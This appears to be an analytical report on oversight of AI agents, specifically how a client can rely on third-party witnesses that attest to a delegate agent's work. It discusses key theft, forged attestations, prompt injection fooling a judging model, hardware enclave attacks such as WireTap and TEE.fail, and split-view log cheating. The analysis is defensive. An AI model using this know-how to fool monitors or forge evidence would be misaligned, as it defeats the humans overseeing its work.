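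Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these parameters rather than measuring them, and they state that none of the results is evidence about a deployed agent. When they varied the two assumptions over a plausible range, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out any checking by the human team itself, so the figure does not describe an audit department whose staff open invoices. The zeros for the rewritten log and secret coordination depend on the assumption that ordinary logs can never reveal those faults, but not on either percentage.

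The high figures are just as sensitive to assumptions. The 77.3% for the external firm with separate components relies on models from several vendors rarely missing the same faults. If they do so at the rate assumed for grade 2, the firm's lowest result falls to 45.8%, the same as for the proposed minimum.

### Should the lowest grade decide?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that a dishonest delegate needs only one weakness. If the delegate controls the witness, it can get any statement signed. If the witness shares components with the delegate, both may overlook the same fault. If the delegate can alter the evidence, even an honest and capable witness will reach the wrong conclusion. With an average, a strong mandate could hide any of these weaknesses.

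Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. They compared each overall grade with the model's detection rate for the fault the audit was worst at catching, both scaled from 0 to 1. Averaging the three grades gave an audit too much credit in 92.2% of combinations, taking the lowest did so in 26.6%, and multiplying them did so in 15.6%. But multiplying gave too little credit in 34.4% of combinations, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest.

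They also acknowledge that the scales are ordinal. A 2 is better than a 1 on the same axis, but a 2 for control isn't necessarily equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Suppose someone added a level to the control axis for the delegate's sister companies, just below the level for an outside firm that the delegate hires. The outside firm would move from 2 to 3, so an audit graded (2, 3, 3) would become (3, 3, 3) and its overall grade would rise from 2 to 3, although the audit itself had not changed.

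In the table, the internal team with separate components has an overall grade of 1, but it outperforms the proposed high-risk minimum, which has a grade of 2, on every fault except the rewritten log. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% on their worst fault. C should therefore ask for all three grades and treat the lowest as a warning about where to look.

The result also depends on which faults the model includes. None of the four requires an evidence grade of 3, so the protected hardware adds nothing in the model. If Ghanem and Al-Bander add a fault in which the provider invents records before logging them, every audit with an evidence grade of 2 or less, including the proposed minimum, scores zero on it. C has to decide whether it needs to guard against that kind of fabrication before it can say which witness is good enough.

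### Is a different model better?

Sion and April's experiment offers some measured evidence on shared components, and it does not favour using a different model as the verifier. They used three small software services with 46 planted faults. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier then wrote tests from the specification before it saw the builder's code, and added more afterwards. The verifier was the same model in a fresh conversation in one condition, and GPT-5.5, from a different provider, in another.

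Averaged over five runs, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults and the same-model verifier's tests detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on the other 34. GPT-5.5 also detected 85.1%. It did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none.

The result is weaker evidence against the components axis than it looks. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job. The builder's finished programs were also correct in all 15 trials, so the only faults to detect were the planted ones. The study therefore could not show whether a verifier repeats a mistake that the same model made as a builder, which is the risk that using a different model is meant to reduce.

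For C, the loss in ability from using a different model can outweigh the gain in independence. A fresh conversation with the same model improved detection. Ghanem and Al-Bander leave conversation history out of their definition of shared components, so their grades might not reflect a useful difference between two witnesses.

### Who chooses and pays the witness?

The best evidence on control comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which rates a 2 for control on the scale above.

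The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

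- The research team assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the plants, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

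To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of those plants. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

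Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and each still reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, which strongly supports judging independence by structure.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, a flat fee does little if a plant can add a bribe and nobody repeats the readings. The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

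These results also suggest that the model by Ghanem and Al-Bander is too optimistic in assuming that a witness paid by the delegate reports 90% of the faults it catches. In Gujarat, about 44% of the repeat readings under the old system were over the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' own readings were, so auditors reported roughly 35% of violations. Under the new system, the same calculation gives about 86%. The comparison is loose, because an auditor who takes no sample hasn't caught a violation to report. Still, replacing 90% with 35% in the model would reduce the lowest result for the external firm with separate components from 77.3% to about 30%.

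### From pollution auditors to software witnesses

Even when W is a program, the company that runs it wants repeat business, and that company chooses the model, the sample size and the standard for a pass. If B can choose among witnesses, it has a reason to pick the most lenient, and the companies that run them have a reason to relax their policies. Every attestation could then be accurate even though the checks were too weak to find anything.

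C could copy most of the Gujarat design by drawing a witness at random from an approved list, fixing the fee in advance, rechecking some of the attestations and paying more for accurate work. Software introduced across Gujarat in 2015 assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose the assignments, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre whose affiliates ran the experiment. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed cost. That suggests B could fund W's work as long as B could not choose W or change its fee.

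Files are easier to recheck than chimneys. Pollution can change between an audit and a repeat reading, and in Gujarat the repeat reading typically came ten days after the audit. B's file has a fixed hash, so a second witness can examine the same bytes. If W falsely attested all ten files and C rechecked each with a 20% probability, C would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of rechecking at least one. The second witness would still have to notice the error, which is less likely if it uses the same model as W.

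Better attestations may not improve B's work unless B faces a penalty for failure. The plants in Gujarat had reason to respond because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity, and it reserved the harshest penalties for the worst readings. C would need a comparable threat, such as withholding B's fee or ending the contract.

Random assignment also doesn't prevent a witness from sharing components with the agent it checks. If every witness on C's list runs the same model as B's agent, C can choose one at random, pay it fairly and still get a witness that overlooks the same invoices as B's agent.

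## What happens when the only witness is compromised?

A witness is compromised when it issues false attestations that pass verification. This can happen even if C chooses W carefully, pays it a fixed fee and confirms that it shares nothing with B, because someone could still steal W's signing key. If C relies on W alone, C cannot tell from the attestation itself that W is compromised.

### How a witness can fail

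A thief who copies W's private key can sign attestations on another computer. C then receives a forged attestation with a valid signature and a matching hash. C might expose the forgery by asking W whether it issued the attestation, because W's own records don't contain it. This check no longer works if the thief can also edit W's records.

W's operator may also lie, perhaps because B bribed it or a criminal or government forced it to. Asking W is then useless, because W will confirm the false attestation. C needs evidence from another source, such as the supplier or the host of the purchase orders.

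A judging witness can be honest, keep its key safe and still certify a false result. The hidden instruction that misled B's agent might also mislead W's model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) uses the term "confident-wrong" for an answer that is fluent, well formed and incorrect, with no sign of doubt. The paper applies the term to agents that do the work, but it also describes a mistaken witness. W may repeat the mistake if C asks it to recheck the result. An honest W will at least cooperate with an investigation and hand over the input that deceived it.

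An outage differs from a compromise because W issues nothing false. C should still refuse to pay without an attestation, but it may waive the requirement if the outage lasts too long. An attacker who cannot forge W's signature may therefore try to take W offline.

| Failure | What C receives | What W says if C asks | Earlier attestations in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief uses W's key | A valid attestation | "We did not issue this", if W's records are intact | All those under the same key, unless outside evidence dates them |
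| Operator lies or gives in to coercion | A valid attestation | "We issued this" | All those the operator could have falsified |
| Input deceives an honest judge | A valid attestation | "We issued this" | Those that the same trick could have affected |
| Outage | Nothing | Nothing | None |

### Why a forgery looks genuine

A valid signature shows that someone used W's private key, but not who used it or whether the statement is true. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, says, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie," and the same applies to a witness.

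In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated tasks. An agent could request a protected action, such as a payment, and a program checked the signatures before carrying it out. They define the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past the program, so the cut is one when a single signature is enough.

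In 80 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, every false claim led to an action when the attacker controlled enough signers to reach the cut, and none did when the attacker controlled fewer. This confirms that the mechanism works as described, but it is weak evidence about models in general, because Llama was the only model to pass a pilot that selected models partly for their behaviour.

The signature check is still valuable. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, Llama requested the protected action in 54.2% of cases where the proof was invalid, and another model, Nemotron 3 Super, in 52.1%, but the program blocked every request. A sole witness therefore protects C only from people who cannot use W's key.

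### Why older attestations become doubtful

Suppose a thief copies W's key on 10 June, and W discovers the theft and revokes the key on 20 June. If C discards only the attestations dated in those ten days, it may miss forgeries, because the thief can put any signing date on them. An attestation dated 3 June could be genuine, or the thief could have made it on 15 June.

Someone who first sees the attestation after the theft cannot tell which. Unless a public log or an outside timestamp shows that it existed before 10 June, the doubt extends back to the day W started using the key. W may also not know when the theft happened, in which case any cut-off date is a guess.

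Backdating is less of a threat to new payments. C would refuse a backdated record whose nonce did not belong to the current job. If C stored the genuine attestation on 3 June, it can also tell that the attestation predates the theft.

An auditor cannot rely on C's memory in the same way, because C might have altered its files, so the main danger is in later disputes. If A complained in July about work that B did in May, B could buy a forged attestation from the thief, dated May, as false proof that W had approved the work. Other delegates' genuine attestations would also lose their value as evidence, because they would look the same as forged ones.

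### How one witness concentrates the risk

Suppose 10,000 results need an attestation, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker compromises any given witness. The expected number of suspect results is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, whether one witness signs everything or each result has its own witness.

The averages match, but the outcomes do not. With one witness, there is a 99% chance that no results are suspect and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. With separate witnesses that fail independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the number of suspect results will almost always fall between 70 and 130. Hiring 10,000 witnesses would be absurd, so the table also includes 100 witnesses that sign 100 results each:

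| Arrangement | Expected suspect results | Standard deviation | Chance of any suspect result | Chance of more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One witness for all | 100 | 995 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 witnesses, 100 results each | 100 | 99 | 63% | 0.05% |
| A separate witness for each result | 100 | 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The best arrangement depends on how much damage C can absorb. If C has enough staff to recheck 500 results but could not cope with 10,000, it should spread the work among several witnesses. If a single false result would be a disaster, one witness is better, because it leaves a 99% chance of no compromise. Routine invoices are closer to the first case.

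The assumption that every witness has the same 1% risk of compromise may also be wrong. A witness that signs 10,000 results can afford better security than one that signs 100, but it is a more rewarding target. If better security cut its risk to 0.1%, the expected number of suspect results would fall to 10, though the worst case would still be 10,000.

### A chain of five steps

Suppose a job passes through five agents in turn, a witness attests each step, and each witness has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If all five steps share one witness, the chance that a compromise affects the chain is 1%. If each step has its own witness, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, because the final result depends on all five. The same arithmetic applies to outages. If each witness is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, a job that needs five witnesses stalls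 about 4.9% of the time.

In return, each compromise affects fewer attestations. A compromised witness at step 4 casts doubt directly on that step alone, rather than on all five as a shared witness would. The work up to step 3 still stands, so A could restart from there. But a false result at step 1 can corrupt everything built on it. *PCM* warns that once an agent accepts a false claim, every later agent treats it as a premise.

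With many jobs, the way A divides them among witnesses can matter more than the number of witnesses. If the 10,000 results come from 2,000 chains of five steps, A could give each of five witnesses one step of every chain, or 400 whole chains:

| Arrangement | Chance that any chain is affected | Chains affected by one compromise | Expected affected chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness for everything | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
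| Five witnesses, one for each step | 4.9% | 2,000 | 98 |
| Five witnesses, 400 whole chains each | 4.9% | 400 | 20 |

Dividing the work by step gives the worst figures, because each witness takes part in every chain. Dividing it by chain limits one compromise to 400 chains without raising the average. Dividing by step has one advantage that the table leaves out, since an honest judging witness at step 3 might notice a false result from step 2.

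*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design with two modes, one of which depends on a single auditor to check the integrity of the whole chain. In that mode, each agent checks only the message from the agent just before it. In the other, every agent rechecks the chain so far, so agents can catch much of the tampering even if the auditor fails. The auditor also uses a language model to look for wrong answers and other misconduct that valid signatures cannot reveal. In that role it is a judging witness, and a deceptive input might fool it.

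### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates linking a website's name to its public key. Browsers accepted its signature as proof that a user had reached the right site. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (2012) is the final report on the break-in at DigiNotar by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated it.

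An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The signing keys were in a protected hardware module, but an intruder who controlled a certificate server could use any active key. All eight certificate servers were compromised. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) found that one user name and a weak password gave access to all of them.

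Investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates, and Fox-IT describes that list as incomplete. The certificates carried names including Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities.

#### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when a repaired automatic test found certificates that did not match the company's records. According to Prins, it revoked 128 false certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, 332 in all. By the end of the month, the company believed it had contained the breach, but it had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain.

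*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or government authorities. Meanwhile, an attacker was using the Google certificate to pose as Google and intercept traffic. Requests to check that certificate rose sharply on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT treats that number as a very rough guide to how many people the attack affected. The attacker may have obtained these people's emails and passwords.

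The warning that exposed the attack came from outside DigiNotar. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran reported that the Chrome browser had blocked a Google page. An ordinary check would have accepted the certificate's signature, but Chrome applied an extra check to certificates for Google's own sites. DigiNotar's status service would not have revealed the problem, because it normally returned "good" for certificates missing from its records, as the Google certificate was. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the service to return "revoked" for any certificate it did not recognise.

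#### The removal of trust

Nobody could establish how many other false certificates existed. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out false certificates. The software may also have let the intruder issue a certificate with the same serial number and validity dates as a genuine one, which is close to the backdating problem. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

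Mozilla (2011), the maker of the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities and told affected websites to find another supplier. *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (Mozilla, 2011) states that the removal was permanent. Mozilla's reasons included the unknown scope of the breach and DigiNotar's failure to notify Mozilla six weeks earlier, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site.

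Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's computer emergency team believed they were safe. The government withdrew that assessment after an audit, according to a Mozilla statement quoted on the software development site Launchpad. On 3 September, it publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar.

Even with DigiNotar off the list, a DigiNotar certificate could still pass if another trusted authority had cross-signed it, so on 6 September Mozilla (2011) updated Firefox to reject DigiNotar explicitly. If C's software accepted any witness that another trusted witness vouched for, C could face the same problem and would have to block W's key explicitly. Other relying parties would also have to learn of the revocation. Liu and Yu's prototype lets a verifier reject a revoked key but has no lasting way to pass the revocation on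 to other verifiers.

#### The honest customers

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers included lawyers, notaries, judicial officers and ministries. Customers with genuine certificates still had to replace them, because nobody could reliably tell genuine certificates from false ones.

Replacing the DigiNotar certificates took time. Revocation of the government and legal-signature certificates finished only on 28 September, 25 days after the government withdrew its trust. Most of the remaining public certificates were revoked on 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its DigiNotar certificates with extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

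These customers could at least go to a competitor, but a company that had built its payments around W alone would have to stop paying or pay without attestations. On the web, any authority on a browser's list could vouch for any website, so a breach at DigiNotar endangered Google's users. C can limit that danger by accepting W's key only for the jobs it has assigned to W.

### Does a fallible witness still beat none?

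One can accept all of this and still prefer W to B's unsupported word. Mittal defends attestation as a way to save effort, not as the foundation of trust. A caller that stops trusting a witness can go back to testing delegates itself and learning from the results. If a witness is corrupt, the caller then loses some efficiency but is no worse off than if the witness had never existed.

That argument holds only if the caller can do its own checks, which C cannot do while A keeps the purchase orders confidential. The caller must also notice that something is wrong. Mittal suggests comparing a witness's statements with later outcomes, but concedes that a corrupt witness can profit until callers have seen enough outcomes. The defence also fails if callers have stopped doing their own checks because they trusted the witness.

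Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much trust reduces checking. Three copies of a model and a scripted teammate played a series of escape games. Each player knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needed all four answers to escape. Checking another player's puzzle cost a coin. A wrong answer eliminated the player who submitted it, but if nobody submitted an answer, the game eliminated a player at random. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

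When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable teammate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 |

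The sample was small, with five runs per model in the reliable condition, and the teammate was a fellow player rather than a witness. Also, checking less was not a mistake in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, and in the scenarios where the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. C is under less pressure because it can usually delay a payment.

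Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet increased their checks again when the teammate failed after three reliable games. But the players had clues, such as conflicting answers or a teammate's death. C gets no such clue from a forged attestation until a supplier complains or money goes missing.

People may behave similarly. In a user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in the system they used at 5.5. They often checked intermediate results early on, but less in the second half of the session. The ratings measure trust in different things, and the researchers also attribute the decline in checking to fatigue and haste, so the study does not show that trust caused it.

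Zhu and colleagues offer evidence closer to attestation. In a test on 24 tasks, a message with authenticated, delegated authority made two models 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim. It had a similar effect on true claims, so the models relied on the message more without becoming better at telling true from false. A later test presented a verified identity without delegated authority and found no consistent effect, which suggests that a signature alone does not always make a model less careful. The rate of acting on false claims stayed at 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.3% for Llama, and fell from 50% to 0% for Nemotron.

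An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose C can inspect some of the evidence, and its own spot checks catch 60% of bad files. W catches 90%, and C responds by cutting its checks by three-quarters, so that they catch only 15%. If W's misses are independent of C's, the results are:

| Situation | Bad files that get through |
|---|---|
| No witness, full checks by C | 40% |
| W works properly, reduced checks by C | 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5% |
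| W approves every bad file, reduced checks by C | 85% |
| W approves every bad file, full checks by C | 40% |

With a 1% chance of compromise, an average of 9.3% of bad files would get through, compared with 40% without a witness. The chance of compromise would have to exceed about 41% for C to be better off without W.

That average assumes that bad files arrive at the same rate whether or not W is compromised. But an attacker who controls W has an incentive to send as many as possible while in control, because 85% would get through. C can bring that figure back to 40% by keeping its own checks at full strength. If software sets the rate of those checks, C's staff and payment agent cannot reduce it in response to W's good record.

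## Can hardware, public logs or repeatable checks make one witness safe enough?

C might keep W as its only witness and try to limit the damage a compromise can do. It could require W to run on hardware that protects its program and key, which makes some compromises harder. To make compromises easier to detect, it could require W to publish every attestation in a log or to leave enough evidence for someone else to repeat its checks. All three measures leave C depending on someone besides W, such as the chip maker or the log's operator.

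### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that the isolation holds even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' systems on one machine. If W ran its witness program in an enclave, neither W's administrators nor its cloud company should be able to read the signing key or change the program while it runs.

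C cannot look inside W's computer, so it relies on hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the code it is running:

1. W publishes the source code of its witness program, and C reviews it.
2. The processor loads the program into an enclave and computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. The program creates a new signing key inside the enclave.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the new public key with its own key, which the chip maker has certified.
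5. C checks the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it reviewed. If they match, C accepts attestations under the new key.

For step 5, C must be able to build the program from the source code and get the same hash. If every build differs slightly, C cannot tell whether the enclave is running the code C reviewed.

An enclave guards against key theft and a dishonest operator. W's operator could no longer make the program sign "PASSED" after a failed check, unless the published code allowed it. But an enclave doesn't stop a hidden instruction from misleading W's model, and the operator can still switch the machine off. Forough and his co-authors also note that an agent's memory, tools and messages may lie outside the enclave even when its model runs inside. They found no established framework that protects a whole agent system.

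Enclaves could also fix a weakness in Liu and Yu's prototype, which is that the runtime that signs the records belongs to B. If B ran the runtime in an enclave, C could check that B had not replaced it with a version that signs false records.

#### A judging witness in an enclave

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes a design for checking files that their owner will not disclose, which is C's problem with A's purchase orders. A language model working from an enclave reads the files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and gives no explanation. In the invoice job, A would hold the files, C would ask the questions and W would be the program in the enclave:

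1. A signs a ticket with a nonce, the time and the limits of the audit. Rowstron's examples are 40 questions, with 50 requests to A's files for each.
2. A starts W's program in an enclave. Hardware attestation links W's new key to the program and the ticket.
3. A gives W a signed list with the hash of every file. If a file later fails to match its hash, W aborts the audit.
4. C checks the hardware attestation and asks a question, such as "Do all 20 verdicts in file 7 match the purchase orders?"
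5. W searches and reads A's files. Both sign a running hash of every request and reply.
6. W sends its answer to A, which countersigns it along with the hash of the transcript. W then signs the attestation for C.

These limits would suit the invoice job. Each question could cover 20 verdicts, because reading 20 invoices, 20 purchase orders and one file of verdicts takes 41 requests. Ten questions would cover all 200 verdicts. A hosts the witness, which would normally undermine W's independence from A, but A cannot alter the program without changing its measurement. A can still refuse to countersign an unfavorable answer, so C should treat a missing attestation as a failure.

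The limit on questions also protects A. Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most two bits, so the 40 answers in a session reveal at most 80 bits. C would need at least four sessions to extract a 256-bit secret key, so A has to limit the number of sessions too.

Rowstron concedes that the design cannot prevent prompt injection, but the signed transcript commits A to the exact files that W read, so a hidden instruction leaves evidence. That evidence may not help C much. The full transcript can be read only with A's private key, and C may have paid before anyone looks at it. A supplier who planted the instruction has signed nothing. Rowstron suggests asking W whether the files contain signs of an attack, but the instruction may already have compromised W.

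Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal tools. The first, TLA+, was used to explore the possible states of a simplified model in which a dishonest owner shows two versions of a file at once, replays old signatures and tries to forge attestations. Whenever the outsider accepted an answer, the signed chain included any malicious content the witness had read. Rowstron then used Tamarin to test the protocol's cryptography against an attacker who controls the network, and confirmed that such an attacker cannot obtain the files, impersonate the enclave or alter the transcript unnoticed. These results concern messages and signatures, so they cannot show that W's answers are right.

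#### How good were the answers?

Rowstron tested the witness on 21 published codebases, each with a research paper describing it. The witness had to answer five questions about each:

- Does the code implement the paper?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Is its cryptography correct?

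An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

On the first two questions, the witness answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron's own inspection suggested that the other five answers were also right. One repository, for example, lacked the Linux kernel changes its paper described. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, the witness correctly answered "no" in all 42 cases.

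The other three questions concern only the code, so swapping the paper should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the 42 answers to the first two questions. Eight of the 18 changed answers were about whether the cryptography was correct, and five of those switched between "yes" and "no".

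Rowstron also gave the questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. Its answers differed from 11 of the witness's 105 original answers. In one case, the witness had judged a codebase complete, but the tool found that the source files contained no working logic. The agreement on the other 94 is weak evidence of accuracy, because the tool and the witness both used Gemini models and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

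Rowstron's computer lacked a suitable enclave, so he emulated one, and the experiment did not test the hardware. The model ran on an outside provider's servers. In that setup, hardware attestation covers the program that requests a judgement but not the model that makes it. A's files also leave the enclave, and C has to trust the provider to return the model's real answer. A smaller model could run inside the enclave, but Rowstron expects it to perform worse.

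#### TRACE

Relying parties would find hardware evidence easier to use if every supplier recorded it the same way. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification for such records. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation, which would provide neutral governance.

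PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the download page for a preview version from June, includes a sample record for a payment agent:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and a hash of its weights |
| Hardware | Type of enclave and measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them |
| Data | Level of confidentiality |
| Tools | Hash of the tool transcript and the number of calls |
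| Appraisal | A verifier's conclusion and the policy it applied |
| Registry | Link to an entry in a public log |

The sample lists three tool calls. If B's agent had to fetch 200 purchase orders one at a time, C would know from that number that something was wrong. But the sample has no separate field for a hash of the agent's output or for whether the output is correct, so C would still need an attestation from W that covers B's file.

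The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks. The downloads indicate interest, but they do not show how many agents produce TRACE records or how many relying parties check them.

#### Trust in the chip and its location

Hardware attestation depends on the processor's key. An attacker who obtains such a key can create its own signing key and falsely certify that this signing key belongs to W's program in a genuine enclave, all without breaking into W.

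In autumn 2025, researchers including teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that attackers can forge attestation statements from Intel's enclaves. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses enclaves, summarises two of their attacks. Both required physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a key from an older type of Intel server, and the researchers used the key to forge statements that Intel's verification software accepted. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes on newer hardware and produced a statement that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing a nonsensical measurement. The researchers told SecurityWeek that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on these enclaves.

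Intel replied to the WireTap research that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such physical attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and says it plans no mitigations. According to the Ritual employee's post, software updates cannot remove the weakness, so it will last as long as the affected machines.

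A well-guarded data centre makes these attacks much harder, but hardware attestation may not reveal where a machine is. According to the post, Google's cloud service does not sign a statement tying its Intel and AMD enclaves to its own buildings, so an enclave in a basement could produce evidence that looks the same. An attacker could extract a key from a server it owns and pose as W running in a guarded data centre.

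Intel advises relying parties to consider how well a machine's owner protects it. It has also published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a specific processor. The software for it was not yet available when the post appeared. With such an endorsement, C could reject machines whose operators are unknown, but it would have to trust the data centre's operator as well as the chip maker.

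Guards do not help if the cloud company is dishonest. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers in 2026 found a way for a malicious cloud host to forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access. Flaws in firmware, the software built into hardware, are easier to repair than physical ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces updates for a flaw that let a privileged attacker undermine the same type of enclave on some processors. Hardware attestation can include the firmware version, so C can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

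### Public logs

If W sends its attestations only to their recipients, it may never learn that someone has forged one. A public append-only log lets W and others look for forgeries. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For eight attestations, the operator hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into the root. Changing any attestation changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the log's size and the time.

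An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular attestation. To check attestation 3, C does the following:

1. It computes the hash of attestation 3.
2. It combines that with the hash of attestation 4.
3. It combines the result with the hash covering attestations 1 and 2.
4. It combines that result with the hash covering attestations 5 to 8 and compares the final hash with the signed root.

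The operator has to send only three hashes, and doubling the size of the log adds one more. TRACE's own software package has an entry in the public log of Sigstore, a service for signing software, and PyPI gives the entry's number as 1,803,839,626. In a single tree with that many entries, an inclusion proof would need about 31 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still begins with everything in an older version. Suppose C saved the root when the log held four attestations, and the log now holds eight. The operator sends C the hash covering attestations 5 to 8, and C combines it with the saved root. The result should match the new root, but it won't if the operator has altered or removed any of the first four attestations. Logs of other sizes work the same way but need a few more hashes.

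#### Split views

A dishonest operator can pass both checks by keeping two logs. Suppose a thief uses W's key to forge an attestation, and the log's operator cooperates. The operator shows C a log that includes the forgery and W a log that omits it, which is called a split view. C's inclusion proof is valid, each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, and W finds nothing wrong.

C and W can detect a split view by comparing signed roots, because two different roots for a log of the same size prove that the operator cheated. They can do this without contacting each other directly if outside observers check that each new root is consistent with the last one they saw, then countersign it. C can refuse any root without enough countersignatures. Log designers often call these observers witnesses, but they vouch for the log rather than for an agent's output. TRACE has a public registry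 based on a Merkle tree, and its users would need similar protection.

#### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, after the DigiNotar break-in. Certificate authorities submit website certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject a certificate without signed evidence of logging. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates in their name that they never ordered.

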